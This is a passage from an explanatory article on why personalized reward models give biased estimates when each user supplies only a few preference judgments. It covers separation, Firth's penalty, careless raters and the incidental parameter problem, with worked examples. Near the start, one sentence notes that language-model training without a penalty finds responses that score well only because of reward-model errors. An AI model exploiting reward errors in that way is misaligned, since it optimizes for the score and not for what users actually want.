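# Bias in personalized reward models when each user gives only a few judgments

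## What does a personalized reward model estimate, and from how much data?

A reward model takes a prompt and an AI system's response and returns a number, the reward, that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers fit it to human judgments, most often choices between two responses to the same prompt. A personalized reward model returns a separate number for each user, instead of one for everybody, so it has to estimate each user's taste, usually from a handful of that user's choices. Statisticians have known since the 1940s that when each unit (here, each user) has its own unknown quantity and only a few observations, estimates can have errors that persist however many units are added.

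### From choices to rewards

Reward models came into wide use through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training language models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate responses people wrote as demonstrations. Next, people compare pairs of the model's responses, and developers train a reward model on the comparisons. The reward model is typically a language model too, with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the original language model to produce responses that earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. Without the penalty, training tends to find responses that score well only because of errors in the reward model.

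A system can also use a reward model without further training, by generating several responses and showing the user the one with the highest reward. Either way, errors in the reward affect the responses users see.

Nobody observes a reward directly. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, connects rewards to choices. If two responses to a prompt have rewards r(y) and r(y′), a person picks y with probability

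logistic(r(y) − r(y′)), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Maximum likelihood fits the model by finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, and no amount of data can determine where zero lies. Liu and colleagues point out that when the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, the fit is a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Theorems about logistic regression therefore apply to rewards of this form.

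### One reward for people who disagree

The standard procedure pools everyone's judgments, which assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another does not depend on who is choosing. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls this assumption preference uniformity. The paper shows that a sufficiently flexible reward model, fitted to pooled judgments, gives each response in a pair a probability of being preferred equal to its share of the votes.

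Suppose that 70% of users pick response A over response B 90% of the time, and the other 30% pick A only 20% of the time. The pooled probability of picking A is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, which is off by 0.21 for the majority and by 0.49 for the minority. Li and colleagues prove that the smaller group always gets the larger error, and that its error grows with the size of the other group.

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) examine how a system should choose between A and B. If the system does not know who the user is, its best option is to show A every time, which matches the user's choice with probability 0.69. If it knows each user's taste exactly, it can show A to the majority and B to the minority, which raises the probability to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87. This gain disappears if users agree, and Barreto and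 colleagues show that a model able to tell users apart may then need more data to reach the same accuracy than one that cannot.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected feedback on 21 language models. They estimated that, in their US sample, the most popular model would be a participant's top choice only 45% of the time when compared with three others. This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks, because people with identical tastes would also split their votes if they chose with some randomness. Telling taste from randomness takes several judgments from the same person.

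### The personalized form and a running example

Most personalized reward models share one general form. Write φ(y) for a list of K numbers describing a response, the reward features, which are the same for all users. User u has a list of K weights, w_u, and the reward is

r_u(y) = w_u · φ(y),

that is, each feature times the user's weight on it, added up. Barreto and colleagues learn the features from many people's choices, then freeze them and estimate only the weights when a new user arrives. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, write the weights as a population average plus a personal deviation, so that setting the deviation to zero recovers a single reward for everybody. Whichever way one writes it, each user brings K new unknowns, and only that user's own judgments bear on them directly.

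An example with a single personal number is enough to show most of what can go wrong. Take pairs in which one response is longer than the other, and let x be the quality advantage of the longer response, negative when the shorter one is better. User u picks the longer response with probability

logistic(a_u + b x).

This is the general form with two features, length and quality. Length is 1 for the longer response and 0 for the shorter, and its weight a_u is the user's taste for length. Quality has weight b, which is the same for all users.

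Suppose b = 1. A user with a_u = 1 picks the longer of two equally good responses 73% of the time, and a user with a_u = −1 does so 27% of the time. The first user is indifferent when x = −1, which means the extra length makes up for one unit of lost quality. In general, a user is indifferent when x = −a_u/b. An error in b therefore shifts the estimated trade-off for every user whose a_u is not zero, even if a_u is estimated perfectly.

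Length is a realistic taste to use in the example. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed the PRISM ratings and found that people differ stably in how much weight they give to length. Participants whose written comments asked for shorter answers also gave length less weight when they rated. The example assumes that x is known without error and that a_u is the same on every topic and every day, but neither assumption is guaranteed to hold in real data.

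### What it means to estimate well

Let N be the number of users and T the number of judgments per user. With N = 1,000 and T = 5, there are 5,000 judgments and 1,001 unknowns, which are one taste per user plus b. Adding 1,000 users would add 5,000 judgments and 1,000 unknowns.

An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess at an unknown value. If we repeatedly collected data from the same users, with the same true parameters, and applied the rule each time, the guesses would vary. The bias is the average guess minus the true value, and the variance measures how far the guesses scatter around their average. Bias in this sense is different from prejudice and from "length bias", reward models' tendency to score long responses too highly.

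A consistent estimator converges to the true value as the data grow, but data for personalized rewards can grow in two ways: more judgments per user (T) or more users (N). If T grows, maximum likelihood converges to every a_u and to b, provided the pairs vary in quality. If N grows while T stays at 5, each a_u is still estimated from five judgments, so no estimator can be consistent for an individual taste without further assumptions. The shared weight b enters every judgment, but whether a million judgments are enough to estimate it accurately depends on how the estimator handles the tastes of the 200,000 users who made them.

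A fixed-effects analysis treats each user's taste a_u as a free unknown and assumes nothing about how tastes vary across people. ("Fixed" does not mean that everyone has the same taste.) A random-effects analysis treats the tastes as draws from a population distribution, for instance a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. The analyst then fits the mean, the variance and b, which is three numbers for any N. To guess one user's taste, the analyst combines that user's judgments with the fitted distribution.

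*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies both ideas to numerical ratings, where some people use the whole scale and others bunch their scores together. It fits a separate slope and offset for each rater, then pulls them toward the population averages, more strongly when the rater's fit is noisier.

Random effects make estimates more stable but require assumptions. The assumed distribution must have roughly the right shape, and the usual version also assumes that a user's taste is unrelated to the pairs that user sees. The second assumption fails if people who like long answers tend to ask open-ended questions, on which the longer response really is better. Then a_u and x rise together, and the analysis can attribute some of the effect of taste to b.

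### Three targets

It helps to keep apart three things one might want to know.

- **The user's parameter, a_u.** A system needs it to serve this particular person, and its accuracy depends mainly on T.
- **The shared parameter, b.** It affects every user's reward, including that of a newcomer who has not judged anything yet.
- **The distribution of tastes.** A developer who wants to know what fraction of users prefer longer answers needs this, and needs no individual's a_u at all.

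Data that work well for estimating a population's average preferences can be nearly useless for estimating one person's. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on how far a reward model's average loss on the training data can differ from its average loss over the whole population. For a fixed number of judgments, the bound is tightest when each judgment comes from a different rater, but one judgment gives very little information about that rater's taste.

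A histogram of estimated tastes also doesn't show the true distribution of tastes. Noise in each estimate widens the histogram, so a population in full agreement would look divided. Raj corrects for this by subtracting the average sampling variance of the raters' slopes from the variance of the estimated slopes. The remainder is the estimate of real disagreement.

### How much data people give

Much of the research on personalized rewards uses two public datasets. Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM in late 2023. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, with annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

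| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| What a person records | A rating of each response on a 1–100 slider, with the number hidden | A choice of one response out of four |
| Who writes the prompts | The participant | Opening prompts: the researchers in 62,295 conversations, the annotator in 27,961. Later prompts: the annotator |
| People with conversations | 1,396 | 3,603 |
| Conversations | 8,011 | 90,256 |
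| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |

A comparison in the last row is one prompt with all the responses shown, so neither 19 nor 67 is exactly T. In PRISM, up to four different models answer the opening prompt, and each later turn offers two responses from whichever model the participant rated highest. An analyst turns the ratings into judgments by treating the higher-rated response of a pair as the chosen one. This discards the strength of the preference but also removes differences in how people use the slider. Four ratings yield up to six pairs, and a choice of one response from four yields three. These pairs come from one prompt in a single sitting, so they carry less information than the same number of separate judgments. Eldagla and colleagues, for example, used a median of 225 pairs per user from Community Alignment, which is about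 75 decisions at three pairs per choice. They kept only English-language users with at least 50 pairs.

How much a choice reveals about a user also depends on how the pair of responses was generated. Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep their responses to 50 words or fewer so that length would not confound the ratings, which also makes a preference for longer responses harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues had one model write its candidate responses together, with an instruction to represent diverse values. Responses sampled independently tend to be similar, and a choice between two nearly identical responses reveals almost nothing about the user.

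A simple random-effects analysis assumes that participants' tastes are unrelated to the pairs they judge. This may be false when participants write their own prompts, as they do in PRISM. Each was asked for two conversations on any topic, two about their values and two on a controversial subject. The topics depended on the person. Older participants, for instance, asked more about elections and travel than younger ones did. Two participants who seem to differ in taste may therefore only have asked different questions. This is less of a problem in Community Alignment, where at least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts. Neither dataset includes the quality score x from the running example, so an analyst has to get it from somewhere else.

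These participants were also paid. The PRISM survey and conversations took 70 minutes on average, and few ordinary chatbot users seem likely to spend that long setting up their preferences, so a realistic T is probably smaller. Even with the PRISM ratings, Chen and colleagues found that a median of six conversations per person gave poor estimates of individual weights on concrete features such as length.

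## What goes wrong in one user's estimate after a few judgments?

Suppose a developer already knows everything that users have in common and has to estimate only one person's taste. This is the easiest version of the problem, because no error in the shared weight b can affect the user's estimate. In the running example, the user picks the longer response with probability logistic(a_u + b x), and the developer knows b and x. Even then, the developer can learn very little about a_u from five judgments.

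### Five choices between equally good responses

For example, a user with a_u = 0.5 who judges five pairs of equally good responses (x = 0) picks the longer response with probability 0.62 each time. Maximum likelihood matches the fitted probability to the observed share, so a user who picks the longer response k times out of five gets the estimate log(k / (5 − k)), which has only six possible values.

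| Times the longer response wins | Chance of this result | Estimate of a_u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | −∞ |
| 1 | 6.3% | −1.39 |
| 2 | 20.9% | −0.41 |
| 3 | 34.4% | 0.41 |
| 4 | 28.3% | 1.39 |
| 5 | 9.3% | +∞ |

None of these estimates equals the true value, 0.5. The closest, 0.41, comes up about a third of the time, and the estimate has the wrong sign 28% of the time. Changing one judgment can move the estimate from 0.41 to 1.39. With b = 1, that raises the estimated amount of quality the user would give up for a longer response by almost one unit.

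About 10% of the time, the choices are unanimous and the estimate is infinite. The probability of choosing the longer response all five times is logistic(a_u)⁵, which rises with a_u and never reaches a maximum. This is the simplest case of separation, in which some value of the parameters fits all the choices perfectly. An infinite a_u would mean that the user prefers the longer response however bad it is.

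When a maximum likelihood estimate is infinite, software usually reports a finite number instead. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, fitted the Bradley–Terry model to 262 basketball games, at a point in the season when the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games. A standard program estimated the team's strength relative to the San Antonio Spurs as −19.24, with a standard error of 845, and gave no warning. The true maximum likelihood estimate was minus infinity, and −19.24 was where the algorithm stopped. A naive test on this output found no evidence that the 76ers were worse than the Spurs, who had won 13 of 17. A program that fits a reward to a user whose judgments all agree will likewise return a number that depends on its stopping rule.

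Discarding unanimous users makes the problem worse, since the remaining estimates are too low on average. For a_u = 0.5, the finite estimates average 0.40. For a_u = 2, the choices are unanimous 53% of the time and the finite estimates average 1.13, because every remaining user happened to choose against their taste at least once.

More judgments help, but slowly. With ten, the judgments of a user with a_u = 0.5 are unanimous less than 1% of the time, but those of a user with a_u = 2 are still unanimous 28% of the time. By the usual large-sample formula, reducing the standard error to 0.2 for the user with a_u = 0.5 takes about 106 equal-quality pairs.

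### Eight weights and ten choices

Suppose each user has K weights, w_u, and picks the first of two responses with probability logistic(w_u · d), where d is the first response's features minus the second's. If some w_u gives the chosen response the higher reward in every pair, then every doubling of that w_u makes all the choices more probable, so the estimate is again infinite. Kosmidis and Firth cite a 1984 theorem by Albert and Anderson that the maximum likelihood estimate has an infinite component exactly when the data are separated, including borderline cases where the two responses in some pairs get equal rewards.

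With K features and T ≤ K judgments, separation is certain if the feature differences are linearly independent. Requiring the chosen response in each pair to score exactly 1 higher than the other gives T linear equations in K unknowns, which have a solution because the differences are independent. So all 2ᵀ possible patterns of choices can be fitted perfectly, including patterns produced by tossing a coin. If a model with eight features fits all five of a user's choices, this is no evidence that it has learned anything about the user.

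When T is larger than K, some patterns become impossible to fit. Thomas Cover counted the remaining ones in 1965. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. Write C(T, K) for the number of patterns that a K-weight reward can fit perfectly, and add one more pair. Each old pattern can be extended in at least one way. It can be extended in both ways if some weight vector that fits it is exactly indifferent on the new pair, and requiring indifference uses up one dimension, so C(T, K − 1) patterns have this property. Hence C(T + 1, K) = C(T, K) + C(T, K − 1), which leads to

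C(T, K) = 2 × [ (T−1 choose 0) + (T−1 choose 1) + … + (T−1 choose K−1) ].

Dividing the count by 2ᵀ gives the probability that a user who chooses by coin toss can be fitted perfectly. For K = 8 and T = 10, the count is 1,004 out of 1,024, so the probability is about 98%.

| Judgments, with 8 features | Chance that random choices fit perfectly |
|---|---|
| 8 | 100% |
| 10 | 98% |
| 12 | 89% |
| 16 | 50% |
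| 20 | 18% |
| 24 | 5% |

The count assumes that any K or fewer of the feature differences are linearly independent, which isn't true of pairs built from a single prompt. If a person ranks four responses, the six pairs contain only three independent differences, and the other three are sums of these. With eight features, twelve judgments from two such rankings can therefore always be fitted perfectly, provided the six underlying differences are independent. If twelve judgments are instead decided by separate coin tosses, the count gives an 89% chance of a perfect fit.

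Separation is more common with real users than with random choices, because a user who reliably follows some weight vector makes choices that this vector explains. A perfect fit therefore remains possible at larger T. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) derives the point where it stops being possible when K and T are both large and the features are normally distributed. For random choices, this boundary is two judgments per feature, as in Cover's result. It rises as tastes get stronger, and in the limit of noiseless choices, no fixed number of judgments per feature is enough to prevent separation.

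In one of their cases, restated for the running example, a user picks the longer response 90% of the time and ignores every other feature. The boundary for a finite estimate is then 0.255 features per judgment, or almost four judgments per feature. In simulations with 4,000 observations, a finite estimate existed in every run below a ratio of 0.24 and in none above 0.28. The change would be much more gradual for a user with eight features and thirty judgments, but users with stronger tastes still need to give more judgments before a finite estimate exists.

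### Direction and magnitude

An infinite estimate can still contain some information. The direction of a weight vector determines which of two responses gets the higher reward, and its length determines how far the choice probabilities are from 50:50. Separated data rule out every direction that contradicts one of the choices, but they put no upper limit on the length.

Suppose a user makes five choices, K = 8, the feature differences are independent standard normal numbers, and w_u has length 1. A crude estimate of the direction of w_u is the sum of the five difference vectors, each pointing from the rejected response to the chosen one. This estimate agrees with the user's true reward on about 60% of new pairs, compared with 50% for a random direction. Noise explains only part of this weakness, because five difference vectors span at most five of the eight dimensions, and changing w_u in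 the remaining dimensions doesn't affect the probabilities of the five choices.

*On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression* (Hsu and Mazumdar, 2023) shows how the number of judgments needed to estimate the direction of a user's weights to a given accuracy depends on the user. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this number is proportional to K. For a user with weak tastes, halving the error takes four times as many judgments, and a user whose weights are half as large also needs four times as many. For a user who chooses almost without noise, halving the error takes only twice as many. The omitted constants matter a lot at T = 5, so we can't tell from these results whether five or fifty judgments are enough.

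In *Finite sample rates for logistic regression with small noise or few samples*, Kuchelmeister and van de Geer (2023) treat the direction and length of the estimated weights separately and prove bounds for normally distributed features. When there are few observations or little noise, the direction converges as fast as it would with no noise, but the theorem gives only a lower bound for the estimated length. With more data or more noise, both converge to their targets. The paper illustrates the reason for separating them with an extreme case, in which weights of 10¹⁰ and 10²⁰ on the same feature would produce the same choices in any realistic dataset. Kuchelmeister and van de Geer caution that their constants are too large for the theorem to be useful with small samples, so it explains the pattern but does not predict the error for a particular user.

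An error in the length of w_u doesn't matter if the system only ranks responses by w_u · φ(y), because multiplying all the weights by ten leaves the ranking unchanged. It does matter when the reward trains a language model, since a larger reward makes the penalty for moving away from the original model count for less. It also matters if w_u is the population average plus a personal deviation, the form Eldagla and colleagues use, because the length of the deviation determines how often the user's taste outweighs everyone else's. In the running example b is fixed, so an infinite a_u would make the system choose the longer response every time.

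### Finite estimates are also too large

A user with enough judgments to avoid separation still gets exaggerated weights. *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018) derives the factor by which maximum likelihood inflates the coefficients on average when there are many parameters, a fixed number of observations per parameter, and normally distributed features. Sur and Candès set the variance of the true reward differences to 5, so about 95% of the choices have probabilities between 0.011 and 0.989.

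The average inflation factor is 1.499 with five observations per parameter and 1.168 with ten. With five, the model estimates a true reward difference of 1 as roughly 1.5, so it predicts an 82% preference where the true one is 73%. It estimates a true difference of 2 as about 3, which raises the predicted preference from 88% to 95%. The estimates also scatter more than standard software implies. For coefficients whose true value was zero, the standard deviation was about 4.75, while the classical formula gives 2.66. Dividing the weights by 1.499 would correct the average inflation but not this scatter, which distorts the direction of the weights.

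Few users are in the range this theory describes. With eight features, five observations per parameter means 40 judgments and ten means 80. The median participant in Community Alignment falls between the two, but the median participant in PRISM falls short of both. A user with five judgments and eight features has no finite estimate, so the theory does not apply. The theory is also a large-sample result. The check of the 1.168 figure matched closely (1.170 at 200 parameters), but it used 200 to 800 parameters, far more than eight. For heavy users with a modest number of features, the safest conclusion is that the weights will tend to be too large, by an amount that grows with the number of features and the strength of the user's tastes.

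### Firth's penalty and Warm's estimator

In 1993, David Firth proposed a correction that can be applied to one user at a time. It adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the Fisher information to the log-likelihood. The Fisher information is a matrix that measures how much information the judgments give about the weights at a given value of w_u. A judgment gives the most information when the user is close to indifferent and almost none when the outcome is nearly certain, so the added term pulls the fitted probabilities toward 50:50. With K fixed and T growing, maximum likelihood has a bias of order 1/T, and Firth's correction reduces it to order 1/T².

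For taste in length at equal quality, the penalty amounts to adding half a choice to each side. The estimate becomes

log((k + 0.5) / (T − k + 0.5)).

If a user chooses the longer response all five times, the estimate is now log(5.5 / 0.5) = log 11 ≈ 2.40, a fitted probability of 92%. If they choose it four times out of five, the estimate is 1.10, compared with 1.39 under maximum likelihood.

For the user with a_u = 0.5, Firth's correction removes almost all of the bias, since the average estimate over all six possible results is 0.49. But the standard deviation is 0.91, so a typical error is larger than the taste itself. A system that ignored the judgments and assumed a_u = 0 would be off by only 0.5. For a user with a_u = 2, Firth's estimate is better, with a typical error of 0.85 compared with 2 for assuming zero. Which rule is better overall depends on how widely tastes vary across users,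 which can't be learned from a single user's data.

The correction also fails for strong tastes. Five equal-quality choices cannot give an estimate above 2.40, so every user with a stronger taste than that gets too low an estimate. Even at a_u = 2, the average estimate is only 1.69.

Kosmidis and Firth proved that the estimate is always finite in a model with several weights, provided the feature differences span all K dimensions. The differences can't do this if the user has given fewer judgments than there are features. The determinant is then zero whatever the weights are, so its logarithm is undefined and the method gives no answer. Firth's penalty therefore can't produce an estimate for eight features from five judgments unless someone first reduces the number of features.

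Where T exceeds K but separation persists, Firth's estimate exists but tends to be too small. Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz (2023), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression*, simulated datasets of 2,000 observations with up to about 1,200 parameters. Where maximum likelihood had a finite solution, Firth's estimates averaged 1.016 times the true coefficients, nearly free of the inflation that Sur and Candès found. Where it had none, Firth's estimates were too small. For two observations per parameter and no intercept, the formula they fitted to the simulations implies that the estimates are about 97% of the true size when the reward differences have a standard deviation of √5, but about 41% when it is 5. They offer the formula as a conjecture, and there is no good reason to expect it to be accurate for eight weights.

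*Progression to the mean* (2026), a comparison of methods for clinical prediction, describes the penalty as a popular prior that needs no tuning, shrinks estimates mildly toward a probability of 0.5, and is included in SAS, Stata and R. For personalization, however, 0.5 is an arbitrary target. If most users like longer responses, the population average is a better starting guess for a new user, but using it requires information from other users.

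Researchers in educational testing derived the same correction in a different way. In the Rasch model, the probability that a student answers a question correctly is the logistic function of the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. The running example with b known is the same model, with a_u as ability, −b x as difficulty, and a choice of the longer response as a correct answer. Warm's weighted likelihood estimator, published in 1989, multiplies the likelihood by the square root of the test's information. With one unknown per person, this is identical to Firth's penalty, so it also gives 2.40 for five unanimous choices at equal quality. Partchev notes in *wle {irtoys}*, the documentation of a testing package, that the estimates stay finite for students who get everything right or everything wrong.

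In the testing version, the estimate depends on how difficult the choices are. If the quality advantages of the longer responses are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the user picks the longer one every time, the estimate is about 3.3 instead of 2.4, because the user picked a longer response even when it was two units worse.

Practitioners in that field disagree about whether the correction is worth making. Linacre observes in *Warm's Mean Weighted Likelihood Estimates (WLE) of Rasch Measures* that it usually changes an estimate by less than the standard error. In *The Efficacy of Warm's Weighted Mean Likelihood Estimate (WLE) Correction*, Linacre (2009) used a test of twelve questions with four answer categories each. He found that the correction does remove bias but judged the bias inconsequential for most practical purposes. Such a test yields far more information than five choices between two responses.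 His point still holds here when a user's choices are mixed, because the correction moves the estimate by 0.07 or 0.29, which is small next to a standard deviation of 0.9. But when the choices are unanimous, the correction produces a usable estimate where there would otherwise be none.

### Strong taste or careless choices?

All the errors so far shrink as one user's judgments accumulate. Confusing a weak taste with a careless user is an error that can survive any number of judgments. The Bradley–Terry model attributes all randomness in choices to small reward differences, but people also click without reading. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, model this for the situation in which a chatbot occasionally shows two responses and asks the user to choose. User j picks the response from model A with probability

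1/2 + η_j (μ_j − 1/2),

where μ_j is the probability that an attentive person would pick it, averaged over the user's prompts, and η_j, between 0 and 1, is the user's attentiveness. At η_j = 0 the user tosses a coin.

The paper describes two users who cannot be distinguished using these data. One is fully attentive and has μ_j = 0.6, so they pick model A's response 60% of the time. The other has μ_j = 1 and attentiveness 0.2, and picks it equally often because 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.6. Even a million choices would only give a more precise estimate of the 60%.

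The same thing happens with taste for length. When two responses are equally good, an attentive user with a_u = 0.41 picks the longer one 60% of the time, and so does a careless user with a_u = 2 and attentiveness 0.26. Yet with b = 1, the first would give up 0.41 units of quality for the longer response and the second would give up 2. Pairs that differ greatly in quality can distinguish these users. If the longer response is also better by 5 units, the attentive user picks it more than 99% of the time and the careless one only 63%. But we learn little about taste from such pairs, and a few of them aren't a reliable test, since the careless user would still pick the better response in three out of three with probability 0.25. Cai and Li add that a chatbot provider can't easily plant test questions, because the users write the prompts.

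Outside information can also help decide between the explanations. A developer who knows that μ_j is never above 0.7 can rule out the one with μ_j = 1. Cai and Li go further for most of their analysis and assume that μ is known and identical for all users. That is reasonable for filtering out bad data when everyone's prompts are similar and the goal is a common reward, but in personalization each user's μ is the quantity to be estimated. If μ is assumed to be 0.74, a careful user who likes the two models equally well picks each half the time, and the method assigns that user an attentiveness of zero.

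Their experiments couldn't expose this problem because no attentive user had unusual tastes. They simulated 400 users with 50 judgments each, and a single reward model supplied every attentive user's preferences. At μ = 0.74, keeping only the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the win rate of the language model trained on their choices from 60% to 64% against the untrained model. When both responses came from the same model, so that μ = 0.5, this filtering didn't help, although selecting users by their true attentiveness would have raised the win rate from 59% to 67%.

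## Why do more users not remove the error?

In practice the developer does not know the shared weight b and has to estimate it, along with each user's taste, from the users' judgments. In a fixed-effects analysis, adding more users still does not make the estimate of any one user's taste more accurate.

If the developer fits b and all the tastes together by maximum likelihood, the estimate of b converges to a wrong value as N grows. Even five million judgments from a million users would leave an error in b, although every judgment depends on it. With two judgments per user, the estimate converges to exactly twice the true value.

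Neyman and Scott (1948) gave the first systematic treatment of such cases in *Consistent Estimates Based on Partially Consistent Observations*. They called a parameter structural if infinitely many observations depend on it, and incidental if only finitely many do. In the running example, b is structural and the tastes are incidental. They pointed out that the proofs of maximum likelihood's good properties covered only data without incidental parameters, and showed that the method can fail when there are some. Statisticians now call this failure the incidental parameter problem.

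### Two ratings per user

In Neyman and Scott's example, one instrument measures many different quantities a few times each, and an analyst pools the results to estimate the instrument's error. The same arithmetic applies to numerical ratings. Suppose each user rates T equally good responses on a 100-point scale. User u's ratings scatter around a personal average a_u with variance σ², which is the same for every user. The developer wants to estimate σ², a measure of how inconsistent users are.

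If the scatter is normal, maximum likelihood estimates a_u by the user's mean rating and σ² by the average squared distance of the ratings from those means. If a user whose true average is 58 gives ratings of 60 and 70, the squared distances from the true average are 4 and 144, which average 74, while the squared distances from the user's own mean of 65 are both 25. The mean of a set of numbers is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them, so measuring from the user's mean makes the scatter look too small unless that mean equals the true average.

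The size of the shortfall follows from an identity. For one user with ratings y_1, …, y_T and mean ȳ,

Σ(y_t − ȳ)² = Σ(y_t − a_u)² − T(ȳ − a_u)².

The first term on the right averages Tσ². The variance of a mean of T ratings is σ²/T, so the second term averages σ². The left side therefore averages (T − 1)σ², and dividing by T gives (T − 1)/T times the true variance.

If σ² is 100, the estimate converges to 50 with two ratings per user, to 80 with five and to 95 with twenty. The expected shortfall is the same for every user, so with two ratings each, averaging over more users only brings the estimate closer to 50.

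Dividing by T − 1 instead of T corrects this bias. Neyman and Scott called the objection that the fix is easy "undoubtedly true but beside the point", since maximum likelihood doesn't make the correction by itself. Greene (2004), in *The behaviour of the maximum likelihood estimator of limited dependent variable models*, cautions against overinterpreting the example, because the 1948 paper did not prove that maximum likelihood is biased in general. The bias has to be worked out separately for models of choices.

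### Two choices per user

Suppose each user judges two pairs, with quality advantages x₁ and x₂ for the longer response, and the developer maximizes the likelihood over b and every a_u. The simplest method is to find the best a_u for each b, then choose the b that fits best.

A user who picks the longer response both times gets a fitted taste of +∞, and a user who picks the shorter one both times gets −∞. In both cases the fitted probability of the user's choices is 1 whatever b is, so these users have no effect on the estimate of b.

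Now take a user who picks the longer response in the first pair only. The best-fitting taste makes the expected number of longer choices equal to the actual number, which is one:

logistic(a + b x₁) + logistic(a + b x₂) = 1.

Two logistic probabilities add up to 1 only if their arguments are opposite numbers, so a + b x₁ = −(a + b x₂), which gives

a = −b(x₁ + x₂)/2.

For a user who picks the longer response in the first pair only, the fitted taste is −b(x₁ + x₂)/2, which is minus the average of b x over the two pairs. A user who picks the longer response in the second pair only has the same fitted taste. The fitted reward difference is then b(x₁ − x₂)/2 in the first pair and the negative of that in the second, so each of the first user's two choices has fitted probability logistic(b(x₁ − x₂)/2).

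The true split between the two kinds of mixed user is different. Among users who pick the longer response exactly once, the probability that they do so in the first pair is

e^(a_u + b x₁) / (e^(a_u + b x₁) + e^(a_u + b x₂)) = logistic(b(x₁ − x₂)).

The user's taste cancels out of this probability, so it is the same for every mixed user who saw these pairs. The data therefore follow a logistic curve in b(x₁ − x₂), but maximum likelihood fits them with a logistic curve in half that quantity. It can match the data only by estimating b at twice its true value.

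For example, suppose the true b is 1, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Of a million users who pick the longer response exactly once, about 731,000 do so in the pair where it is also better. The maximum likelihood estimate is the b for which logistic(b/2) = 0.731, which is about 2. With ten million such users, the estimate would vary less but would still be about 2.

Andersen proved this result in 1973, and Arellano's *Discrete choices with panel data* (2003) derives it for the case x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The result holds however tastes vary across users and whether or not tastes are related to the pairs, but it depends on the logistic formula. Chamberlain showed in a 1984 handbook chapter that with other symmetric formulas for the choice probability, the limit generally depends on the distribution of tastes, although it is still 2b if everyone's taste is zero.

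The doubling also holds in finite samples. *The equivalence of two estimators of the fixed-effects logit model* (Abrevaya, 1997) shows that with two observations per unit, the maximum likelihood estimate is exactly twice the conditional likelihood estimate, which is consistent as N grows. Greene notes that this result also covers models with several shared weights, all of which double.

### What a doubled weight on quality does

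If a user has no preference about length and the longer response is better by one unit, the true probability that the user picks it is 73%, but with b = 2 the model predicts 88%. If the longer response is better by two units, the true probability is 88% and the model predicts 98%.

A system that only ranks responses of equal length would still rank them correctly, because doubling b doesn't change which response is better. The ranking can go wrong when quality competes with a user's taste. Suppose a developer estimates b as 2 from the existing users, freezes it, and then collects a very large number of judgments from a newcomer with a_u = 1, half at x = 1 and half at x = −1. The best-fitting taste is then 1.62. The newcomer would actually give up one unit of quality for the longer response, but the model's estimate is 1.62/2 = 0.81. At x = −1, where the newcomer is indifferent, the model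 predicts the longer response only 41% of the time. More judgments at these values of x would not help, because the error comes from b.

These numbers come from the algebra, not from measurements on real users. The factor of two applies to unpenalized maximum likelihood, run until it converges. Developers often penalize large weights or stop training early, and either choice keeps the estimated tastes of unanimous users finite and changes the bias.

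### How quickly more judgments help

There is no such simple formula for more than two judgments per user, so Greene measured the bias by simulation. Each unit had its own constant, like a_u, and all units shared two coefficients, one on a continuous variable and one on a yes-or-no variable, both with a true value of 1. The unit constants were correlated with the continuous variable, as users' tastes may be with the pairs they see. Greene fitted the model 200 times in each setting.

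The table gives the results for the logit model with 1,000 units. The third column multiplies the excess over the true value by T.

| Observations per unit (T) | Average estimate of a coefficient of 1 | Excess × T |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.02 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.70 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.38 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 1.22 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 1.07 | 1.4 |

These estimates are for the continuous variable, and those for the yes-or-no variable were similar. Increasing the number of units from 100 to 1,000 did not reduce the bias, but increasing the observations per unit from 2 to 20 removed most of it. At T = 5, an excess of 38% would turn a true preference of 73% into a predicted 80%.

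Greene also asked whether it is better to ignore the differences between units and fit one constant for all of them. This comparison used the probit model, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal distribution. With three observations per unit, the estimates of the two coefficients averaged 0.95 and 0.66 with pooling and 1.87 and 1.77 with fixed effects. With eight, they averaged 0.80 and 0.60 with pooling and 1.33 and 1.24 with fixed effects. Greene preferred pooling for three observations and found no clear winner for eight. A standard random-effects model, which wrongly assumed that the constants were unrelated to the variables, did worst, with averages of 0.42 and 2.63 for three observations.

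For reward models, this means giving every user a free parameter can make the shared weights worse than in a population reward. But the pooled estimates are also biased, and more judgments from each user don't remove that bias.

### The same error in school tests

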